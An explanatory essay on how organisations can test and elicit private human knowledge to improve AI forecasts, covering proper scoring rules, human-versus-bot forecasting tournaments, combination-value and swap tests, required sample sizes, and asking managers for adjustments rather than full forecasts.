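# Designing contests that draw private human information into machine forecasts

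## What people can know that a forecasting model does not

A forecasting contest asks people to put probabilities on future events and rewards them according to what happens. Organisers have mostly used such contests to find accurate forecasters or to combine many opinions into one good average. In 2026 AI systems became roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on standard questions, which changed the reason for asking people. An organisation that already has a machine forecast (the probability or number a model gives before any person has contributed) gains little from a second forecast of the same quality based on the same evidence, but it does gain from a person who knows something the model does not use. The largest government programme to combine people and models was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2017 to 2020. It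 used far weaker models than today's.

Suppose a factory buys metal castings from a single supplier, and the company wants to know whether next month's order will be late. The company's model has only past orders to work from. One order in five has come late, so the machine forecast is 20%. The plant manager puts the chance at 80%. A delivery driver has told the manager that the supplier dropped its night shift, and last week the supplier asked for payment in advance, which it had never done before. (The case is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.)

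What the driver said is private information, meaning anything with predictive value that a person has and the model does not use. The request for advance payment may well be in the company's email archive, where a model could read it, but the manager's knowledge of that request can still improve the forecast until somebody connects the archive to the model. After that, it adds very little. Obscure facts are also less private than they look. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how an agent from Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDFs and watched Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Reading such documents is no longer enough to give a person an advantage.

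The manager may also have tacit knowledge, which is private information that its holder can act on but cannot easily put into words or data. After years of phone calls with the supplier's owner, the manager may think the owner doesn't sound right and order from a second supplier because of it, yet be unable to write down what has changed. Asking for a probability is one of the few ways to collect this knowledge, since a person who cannot explain a hunch can still say 80% when the model's forecast is 20%. De Neufville grants that language models lack the feel for how things go that people get from living, but now thinks this matters less than it once seemed to, because a fast machine can replace judgement with base rates and detailed analysis. That is plausible for an election with decades of records behind it, but much less so for a small foundry that no newspaper covers.

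The manager also knows the order record, as does everyone else in the purchasing office. Evidence that several forecasters, human or machine, all rely on is shared information, and averaging their forecasts counts it more than once. The record gives odds of 1 to 4 that the order is late. Suppose the signs the manager has noticed are sixteen times as common before a late order as before a punctual one. Multiplying the odds by sixteen gives 4 to 1, which is the manager's 80%. That 80% already includes the order record, so averaging it with the model's 20% counts the record twice and gives 50%, well below the 80% that the evidence supports. If a purchasing clerk who has seen only the order record also says 20%, the average of the three forecasts falls to 40%, although the clerk has added no information about the supplier.

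All of this assumes that the manager has read the signs correctly. Managers also pick up gossip, so a contest needs a way to distinguish managers who have real information from those who are only worried.

### Scoring a probability

One late delivery cannot show whether 80% was a good forecast, but a score averaged over many questions can. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, in units called nats. Its values are zero or negative, and higher is better. (Some statisticians flip the sign and treat it as a penalty.)

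A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score from reporting what he or she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the Brier and log scores as strictly proper.

Suppose the manager believes there is an 80% chance that the order will be late but is tempted to report 95%, perhaps so that head office will take the warning seriously. Given this belief, the manager's expected score is 0.8 times the score if the order is late plus 0.2 times the score if it is on time.

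| Rule and report | Score if late | Score if on time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, report 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Brier, report 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| Log, report 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| Log, report 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.64 |

Exaggerating improves the score a little if the order is late and costs a great deal if it arrives on time. On balance the manager expects to lose by it under either rule. The same holds for any belief. If *p* is what a person believes and *x* is what the person reports, the expected Brier score is

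*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the person's unavoidable uncertainty. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) calculates it as 0.24 for a belief of 0.6. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *x* equals *p*. Moving the report from 80% to 95% adds 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, which is the difference between the two Brier rows in the table.

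Reasonable-looking rules can fail this test. If the penalty is the plain gap between report and outcome, without squaring, the manager who believes 80% expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards overclaiming. Another common rule counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because the manager can do no better than report 80% but would earn the same score by reporting 95%. That is a serious defect for collecting private information, since much of what a person knows may lie in how far it moves the forecast.

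The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but under the log score a person who reports 100% and turns out to be wrong scores minus infinity, so contests that use the log score usually limit how extreme a report can be.

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums up the result as "honesty is the best policy", but this holds only for someone whose sole aim is the best expected score. A manager who plays golf with the supplier's owner also has that relationship to consider.

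### Where machine forecasters stand

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that has it split up the question, search, read, and then settle on a number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, citing 212 sources, after a five-minute run that cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (one of the small group that the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as having exceptional forecasting records) gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but less so than agreement among three independent opinions would be, because all three were probably working from much the same public record.

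The cleanest comparison comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters, called the Pros, answers the same questions at the same time as a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of those. Metaculus chose the bot team by performance on the other questions, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared ones. It also hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

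On a yes-or-no question the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, and a negative number means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the whole run:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Did the Pros win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
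| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If every question were yes-or-no, −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 would mean about a quarter of 1% less. The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time.

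The 95% confidence interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which leaves room for a modest lead by either Pros or bots, so failing to detect a gap does not prove a tie. In the summer individual rankings, four Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten, so adding more bots did not help.

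ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion, though with a weaker comparison. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system, the leader, was 0.41. Cassi's was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The benchmark also has an accuracy index, on which 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for giving every event a 50% chance. By this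 autumn, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, superforecasters scored 68.9 on that index, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

The weakness is that the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024. The institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of questions they never saw, and it concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It promised a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, raises two further objections in *Not So Fast*. First, a sports database helps a great deal in answering some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Second, a system may be repeating market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts on an earlier round had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Both are fair criticisms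 of ForecastBench, but they do little to weaken FutureEval, where people and bots faced the same questions in the same weeks.

The Metaculus Cups, seasonal contests of about fifty questions open to both people and bots, are a less formal comparison. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. In July, the platform's own forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. On 20 August, a bot was leading it, and bots held five of the top ten places.

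Human forecasters and AI systems are about level on ordinary questions, but AI systems seem weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), and the experts Alexander spoke to still put them behind the top superforecasters. Both people and AI systems have been wrong about the progress of AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

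These contests also leave out people with private information, such as a plant manager. Typical FutureEval questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their forecasting record, and they mostly work, like the bots, from public information. Parity in such a contest means that machines now handle public evidence about as well as the best human forecasters do, but it doesn't show how much a Tesla logistics clerk's private knowledge could have improved the forecast.

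### What a contest should reward

A ranking by average accuracy cannot show which of two equally accurate forecasters would improve a model's forecasts. For example, a model and a person might each answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions. The model has good evidence on the first fifty, where it forecasts 90% or 10% and is right nine times in ten. It has no evidence on the other fifty and forecasts 50%. The person has no evidence on the first fifty and equally good evidence on the rest. Each has an average Brier score of 0.17, so they tie. Averaging their forecasts improves the score to 0.13, and using the forecast of whichever has evidence on each question improves it to 0.09. If a second model trained on the same data replaces the person, it also scores 0.17, but averaging the two models' forecasts leaves the score at 0.17.

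A less accurate forecast can still improve a more accurate one when the two are combined. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* summarises a test by the investment firm Bridgewater, whose AI system was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets. Mixing the system's forecast with the latest price nevertheless beat the price alone, so the system's forecast contained information that the price did not. By the same logic, a person who is less accurate than a model can still improve its forecast.

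*The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Anyone who had copied the price would have outranked most of the field while adding no information. A contest that pays people for accuracy invites them to copy the machine forecast in the same way. If it pays by the plain Brier score, a clerk who repeats the model's 20% earns exactly as much as the model would, and the company pays for a forecast it already had.

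Some bot builders already combine models whose forecasts differ. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-ranked open-source entry in the spring tournament, added Grok to its ensemble because Grok's forecasts had a low correlation with the other models'. Metaculus suggests combining strong bots that complement one another rather than adding more strong bots.

The plant manager would probably finish near the bottom of a Metaculus Cup, which includes questions on subjects the manager knows nothing about, such as Nepali elections. On the castings order, if the manager has read the signs correctly, the model's forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.52, and the manager's forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16. In that case, asking the manager would improve the company's expected score on that question by 0.36. Measuring how much a person improves on the machine's forecast for a single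 question takes different statistics from the ones that rank forecasters.

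## Testing whether people add information to the model's forecast

Before a company pays anyone to forecast, it can check whether its people know anything that its model does not use. It needs a set of questions with a machine forecast, a person's forecast and a known outcome for each. Sometimes the human forecasts are already in its records. For example, if the plant manager places a backup order whenever the castings supplier seems unreliable, the purchasing records contain a crude yes-or-no forecast for every past delivery. If no such records exist, the company can ask a few managers for probabilities over several months, which requires little more than their time.

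The managers should answer before they see the machine forecast or consult a chatbot of their own, because otherwise their answers will partly repeat a model's output. The model must not have access to anything written after the date of the forecast. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because the tests used questions that had already resolved and a model's searches can turn up news of the outcome. In a company's test, a leak like that would make knowledgeable managers appear to add nothing to the model's forecast.

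### Combination value

Even a person who is less accurate than the machine can improve its forecast, so the test is whether they tend to depart from it in the right direction.

For each question, let *d* be the person's forecast minus the machine forecast, and let *e* be the machine forecast minus the outcome. If the company moves the machine forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the person's, the error of the mixture is *e* + *wd*. Write E for the average over questions. The Brier score of the mixture is then

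E[(*e* + *wd*)²] = E[*e*²] + 2*wM* + *w*²*A*, where *A* = E[*d*²] and *M* = E[*de*].

The first term on the right is the machine's own Brier score. *A* measures how far the person departs from the machine forecast. *M* measures whether those departures correct the machine's errors, and it is negative when they tend to. For example, when the machine forecast is too low, *e* is negative, and a person who forecasts higher has a positive *d*, so the product is negative. The best weight on the person is −*M*/*A*, and at that weight the mixture's Brier score is lower than the machine's by *M*²/*A*. *When Do Language Models Add Value* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) applies this formula to 4,974 questions and calls the gain the combination value.

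Suppose the machine's Brier score is 0.150, *A* is 0.04 and *M* is −0.01. The best weight is 0.25 and the gain is 0.0025.

| Weight on the person | Brier score of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 0 (machine alone) | 0.150 |
| 0.25 | 0.1475 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 (person alone) | 0.170 |

This person's forecasts are clearly worse than the machine's, but combining the two with a small weight on the person's is more accurate than using the machine's alone. An equal-weight average is exactly as accurate as the machine's forecasts, so a company that tried only that average would wrongly conclude that the person had nothing to add. A person's forecasts are more accurate than the machine's only when the best weight on the person's forecasts is above one half.

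The plant manager is a much stronger case. Suppose the warning signs appear before 80% of late orders and 5% of punctual ones, which keeps the ratio of sixteen to one. The manager then forecasts an 80% chance of lateness for a fifth of the orders and 5% for the rest, while the model forecasts 20% for every order. The model's Brier score is 0.16 and the manager's is 0.07. The best weight on the manager's forecast is 1, because the manager has already taken the order record into account, and this lowers the Brier score by 0.09.

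A person can have a positive combination value without knowing anything about the events. Suppose a model gives 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, and 10% to events that happen 20% of the time. A person who answers 50% to everything would have a combination value of 0.01, four times that of the useful person in the table, because giving that answer a quarter of the weight moves the model's 90% to 80%. The company could have made that correction without asking anybody. It should first use the model's past record to correct any consistent overconfidence or underconfidence, as Tiwari and colleagues did with the forecasts they were trying to improve, and only then measure what people add.

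Luck can also produce an apparent gain. *M*²/*A* is never negative, so if the company picks the best weight and measures the gain on the same questions, even random answers will seem to help. The false gain averages roughly the machine's Brier score divided by the number of questions. With a Brier score of 0.150 and 100 questions, that is 0.0015, more than half the real gain in the example. The company can avoid this error by choosing the weight on one batch of questions and measuring the gain on another.

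### Swapping answers between similar cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, proposed a test that doesn't require choosing a weight. It uses pairs of cases with similar model inputs. For example, two castings orders each have a machine forecast of 20%. The manager says 80% for the first and 10% for the second, and only the first arrives late. The manager's average Brier score on the pair is 0.025. If the two answers are swapped, it rises to 0.725. If the manager knew nothing beyond the model's inputs, the answers would be matched to the orders by chance, and over many pairs such swaps would improve the score as often as they worsened it.

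The full procedure has four steps:

1. Pair up cases that are as similar as possible in the information the model uses.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two answers, leaving the outcomes where they are.
3. Score the shuffled answers.
4. Repeat the shuffle, say, 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled answers do at least as well as the real ones (a tie counts half the time).

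That share is approximately the p-value. A small p-value means the expert would rarely have done so well by luck. The person who always says 50% gains nothing here, because swapping identical answers has no effect.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk measure that combines nine facts about a patient, such as haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

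The physicians' decisions were less accurate than a rule of admitting everyone with a risk score above 1. The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. The rule would have been right 60% of the time and would have admitted 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the physicians.

The pairs told a different story. (In most of them a swap made no difference, because the physicians had treated both patients the same way or both patients had fared the same.)

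| Pairs of patients | Swaps that added errors | Swaps that removed errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The two patients in each of these pairs were identical on the nine facts, so no algorithm limited to those facts could have told them apart, but the physicians often could. One plausible reason is that physicians can ask about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The risk score doesn't include them, and the patient's record may not list them.

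A nine-item score is easy to improve on. A current language model that had read the nurses' notes would leave physicians less to add, and the study can't show how much less. The test also makes no allowance for forecasts that change the outcome. A plant manager who expects a late order and phones the supplier may get the castings on time, and a good forecast will then count as a bad one. This problem is limited at these hospitals because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

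Identical cases also quickly become hard to find. A follow-up by Alur, Laine and colleagues, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. A model that reads news articles and emails will almost never receive the same inputs twice. It is more practical to match cases on the model's forecast, as with the two orders at 20%. When the researchers grouped patients by risk score alone, the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes at most levels of the score. This supports only the narrower conclusion that physicians add information to this model's forecast, because a better model might extract more from the same data. But it is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to supplement its current model.

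The p-value shows whether the expert adds anything but not how much, so a company still needs the combination value to judge whether the information is worth buying.

### Information beyond a reference forecast

Incremental log-likelihood is the log-score equivalent of combination value. To compute it, an analyst fits two statistical models to the same settled questions. One predicts the outcomes from a reference forecast alone, and the other from the reference forecast and the person's forecast together. The incremental log-likelihood is the average improvement in log score, in nats per question, from the first model to the second. The first model can already make the reference forecast more or less extreme, so a person earns no credit for correcting simple overconfidence in it.

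Subtracting the reference's score from everyone's is easier, but it doesn't show who adds information. Suppose the person in the worked example and a clerk who copies the machine forecast answer the same questions, with Brier scores of 0.170 and 0.150. Subtracting the machine's score on each question gives them average relative scores of 0.020 and 0. The clerk, who adds nothing, still ranks ahead of the person, who would have lowered the error by 0.0025. Subtraction can't change the ranking because it takes the same amount from everyone. If people choose different questions, the ranking can change, but only because some chose easier ones. Adjusting for difficulty also removes the reference forecast from the comparison.

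Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) makes this argument and tests it on ForecastBench, where prediction-market prices serve as the reference. In all 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, ranking models by their margin over the market price gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score. In the first round, the market price beat all 130 model set-ups. The top-ranked set-up was a version of GPT-4o that had the price in its prompt, and its estimated contribution beyond the price was slightly below zero.

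Vaticinus Research then measured incremental log-likelihood across some 371,000 model forecasts. Adding any second forecast to the statistical model, even pure noise, raises the fit by an average of 1/(2*N*) nats per question, where *N* is the number of questions, so Vaticinus subtracted that amount. The models' average contribution fell from 0.0046 nats to about 0.001. The corrected figure for 23 human superforecasters was about 0.09 nats. On a typical question, adding a superforecaster's view to the price raised the probability of what happened by about 9%, while adding a model's view raised it by about 0.1%. Newer models showed no sign of contributing more than older ones.

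The gap is striking, but the human data come from a single round of 56 market questions in July 2024. When the analysts scored people and models on the same questions, the difference was 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true difference could be very small or about twice the estimate. The analysts also disclose that they build forecasting systems.

The market price may also have been out of date. According to *The copier line*, the price that ForecastBench showed its forecasters was ten days old by the time forecasts were due. On nearly the same set of questions, the market's Brier score is 0.131 in the Vaticinus analysis and 0.100 in *The copier line*, which used the price on the due date. The most likely explanation is that Vaticinus Research used the older price. If so, some of the superforecasters' 0.09 nats came from ten days of news that many of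 the models could not read. The superforecasters also beat the fresher price, with a Brier score of 0.083, but by a much smaller margin.

Most of the models in the June analysis were also plain chatbots with a prompt, not the search-and-read systems that now lead the rankings. Outside teams' search-and-read systems averaged 0.004 nats, almost all of it from a single round. *The copier line* reports that Cassi AI's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 on the Brier score, while the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 on different questions. Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, but it would be rash to assume that the best systems of late 2026 still add nothing to a market price.

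### The dispute over skilled forecasters

Some of the newest evidence suggests that skilled people no longer add anything to the model's forecast. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in which people and models judged business ventures before their outcomes were known. Combining the best human judge with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. Mixing a strong judge with a weaker one generally made the forecast worse. But an unsuitable weight can produce the same result, as the plain average did in the worked example. The study also combined only finished judgements, and it leaves open whether people and models working together would do better.

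Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* takes the other side, arguing for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other" because, it says, models rely on the past when data are sparse and conditions are changing. That is also an argument for the company's own product. Its best example is a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%.

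Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% for an event that happens lowers the Brier score on that question by 0.0064. The test covered little more than a dozen meetings, and a forecaster who always says 100% scores perfectly until the first miss. Good Judgment also says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in client work, but concedes that the sample is small. Superforecasters have underestimated AI. In a survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat their ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, but several systems had matched it by July.

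On balance, the case that skilled generalists still improve the best AI forecasts on public questions is weak, though nobody has disproved it. But neither the venture tournament nor Good Judgment's examples tested people who had private information about what they were forecasting. The emergency physicians came closer to having it, since they could talk to the patient. An organisation has to run its own test to find out whether its people improve the model's forecasts.

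### How many questions a test needs

Small contributions take a great many questions to detect. By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of finding a real gain while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time. For that, the true value of *M* has to lie about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the size of a person's disagreements is unrelated to the size of the machine's errors, the standard error is roughly √(*AB*/*N*), where *B* is the machine's Brier score and *N* the number of questions. Solving for *N* gives

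*N* ≈ 7.8 × *B* ÷ (combination value).

For incremental log-likelihood, similar reasoning gives about 3.9 divided by the gain in nats. Both formulas assume that the questions are independent.

| What the forecasts add | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 on the Brier score (the worked example) | about 470 |
| 0.01 on the Brier score, with the same machine | about 120 |
| 0.09 on the Brier score (the plant manager) | about 14 |
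| 0.001 nats (models, beyond a market price) | about 3,900 |
| 0.09 nats (superforecasters, beyond a market price) | about 43 |

The estimate of 14 orders for the plant manager is too low, because only about three of them would be late and the formula is unreliable with so few late orders. A few dozen orders would be safer. Still, the knowledge most worth paying for also takes the least data to detect.

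These numbers of questions are enough to show that a person's disagreements correlate with the machine's errors. Showing that the mixture beats the machine on fresh questions takes about four times as many, or 1,900 in the worked example, because the improvement is small compared with the ordinary variation in scores. Tiwari and colleagues had this problem in their follow-up check on 1,173 new questions, which found a gain of 0.0023 with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.0049.

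Comparing average scores is no quicker. *Who has the best probabilities* (2025) shows that the standard error of the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores is at most their typical disagreement divided by the square root of the number of questions. In the worked example, the typical disagreement is 0.2 and the gap is 0.02, so the company would need about 400 questions to be confident that the person is worse than the machine. The person is worse, but knowing this wouldn't help the company decide whether to ask them. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a live test of an AI system on 64 markets, which its developers conceded were too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) found by simulation that the winner of one football forecasting contest, even with perfectly correct probabilities, would have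 needed about 576 matches, rather than the tournament's 64, for a 95% chance of finishing first.

No plant manager will answer 470 questions about one supplier, and at one order a month they would take 39 years to settle. The company can instead pool forecasts across managers and suppliers. Forty suppliers with monthly orders produce 480 settled questions in a year, though if a port strike delays a dozen orders at once, the company learns little more than it would from a single delay. Ten managers forecasting the same order also don't count as ten questions, since their forecasts all depend on one outcome.

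Pooling shows whether managers as a group add information, but not which of them do. When Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half and ranked model set-ups by incremental log-likelihood in each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.09, against 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. A company that used a short pilot to identify its most informative managers would mostly select those who had been lucky.

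With a machine Brier score of 0.150, a pilot of fifty questions can reliably detect a gain of about 0.023 or more. It makes sense to choose questions where managers are most likely to know something, such as those about small suppliers they speak to every week. If the pilot detects no gain, the managers may still know a little, but a contest on those questions would be worth running only if it were very cheap.

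## What to ask people and what to show them first

Once a company has found that its managers know something, it has to choose what to ask them for. The plant manager could give a full forecast, such as an 80% chance that the castings will be late. Or the manager could give an adjustment, which is how far to move the machine forecast to account for what the model does not know. The manager could also just report that the supplier has dropped its night shift and let the model estimate the effect. Companies traditionally ask for the full forecast, but it mixes what the manager knows about the supplier with how the manager interprets the order record, and the model analyzes that record better.

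### A full forecast or an adjustment

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, proposed asking people only how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that they have and the algorithm doesn't use.

Suppose the company wants to forecast how many castings will arrive next month. The model says 200, which is the best anyone could do from the order record. The supplier's current troubles or successes then push the number up or down with a standard deviation of 10. The manager can judge that effect with a typical error of 5, but makes a typical error of 15 when reading the order record. (These numbers are invented too, and the errors are independent.)

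One month the manager thinks the lost shift will mean 12 fewer castings, but misremembers the record and starts from 215, so the full forecast is 203. Compared with the model's forecast of 200, this looks like mildly good news, although the manager has bad news. If asked for an adjustment instead, the manager would have answered −12.

From past months the company can learn what fraction of the manager's departures from the machine forecast to believe. The best fraction is the variance of the real effect divided by the variance of the departures, which also contain the manager's errors. For full forecasts it is

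100 ÷ (100 + 225 + 25) ≈ 0.29,

and for adjustments, which leave out the errors on the order record, it is

100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8.

The machine forecast alone has an error variance of 100, and the manager's full forecasts alone have an error variance of 250. Moving the machine forecast by the best fraction of the change the manager's answer implies reduces its error variance to about 71 if the company asks for full forecasts and to 20 if it asks for adjustments. In the month of the lost shift, the company's forecast would be about 201 if it had asked for a full forecast and about 190 if it had asked for an adjustment.

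The advantage of the adjustment depends on which errors the manager makes:

| Error on the order record | Error on private information | Variance left by a full forecast | Variance left by an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 71 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 33 | 20 |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | 82 | 69 |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in their models. The adjustment's advantage grows with the random error people make on public data, shrinks with the random error they make on private data, and disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters. Consistency matters because if a manager misreads the record in the same way every month, the algorithm can learn the error and subtract it. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions, though neither group had the kind of knowledge a manager gains from years of phone calls with a supplier.

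Some evidence suggests that asking people to estimate a change can backfire. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues) describes a study in which Comerford and Soll questioned more than 2,000 Americans about economic and political trends. The study suggests asking for the level at different dates and calculating the change, because people who estimate a trend directly may follow their political loyalties or answer an easier question. Similarly, a manager asked to adjust a forecast might instead report how worried they feel. Tying the adjustment to something specific, like the night shift, should reduce that risk.

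Adjusting a probability is also harder than adjusting a number of castings. The manager's warning signs multiply the odds of lateness by sixteen, which raises a machine forecast of 20% by 60 points, to 80%, but a forecast of 50% by only 44 points, to 94%. A manager who answers in points therefore has to know the machine forecast. The company could instead ask, "Suppose half of all orders like this one came late. Given what you know that isn't in the model, how likely is this one to be late?" The manager says 94%, which is odds of 16 to 1. The company then multiplies the model's odds by sixteen, which turns a forecast of 20% into 80%. Some people will find the question odd, so it needs a trial before a company relies on it.

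### Telling people what the model uses

The quality of an adjustment depends on how well the manager understands what the model has already counted. A manager who doesn't realise that the model uses the order record may adjust for last spring's late deliveries, which the 20% already reflects. *Forecasting* (2020), a review by Petropoulos and colleagues, lists this double counting as one cause of damaging adjustments, along with optimism and office politics.

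People also tend to use an algorithm's forecast in the same way whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) showed online participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight for every product. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%.

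Suppose the plant manager always answers halfway between the model's forecast and their own estimate. On the castings order, the model's forecast is 20% and the manager has good reason to think 80%, but answers 50%. On an order from a supplier the manager has never dealt with, the model's forecast is again 20%. The manager misreads the record, thinks 40%, and answers 30%, when they should have left the forecast at 20%. Giving their own estimate the same weight every time discards most of the manager's good information and adds error when they have no useful information.

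In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which variables the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. This worked even when participants couldn't see how the algorithm combined the variables. In a third experiment, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. That instruction is close to asking for an adjustment, so the result supports the 2021 paper. However, Tong is an author of both papers, so a replication by another group would be useful.

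Explaining how the model works seems to help less than listing its inputs. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) compared an opaque forecasting system with two transparent versions. Participants left 13.6% of the opaque system's forecasts unchanged, against 38% for one of the transparent versions. Average forecast quality did not differ significantly, and users of that transparent version reported understanding the model less well than the others did. When they adjusted forecasts, their changes were larger on average and more erratic.

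The company can easily list the inputs to a model that uses only past orders, but not those to a language model that searches the web and may also have learned relevant facts in training. For a language model, the company can show managers which documents the model opened and the date of the latest one, perhaps with a short summary of the evidence it relied on. This information is less complete than the lists in the experiments, so it may not cut error by the same 25%.

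### What happens when companies ask for adjustments

Manufacturers and retailers have collected human adjustments to forecasts for decades, usually informally. Software forecasts the sales of each product, and planners change the figures when they know about a coming promotion or just don't like a number. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company's subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products. On average the companies changed 75% of their forecasts, and the food company changed 91%. At the three companies other than the retailer, these changes lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

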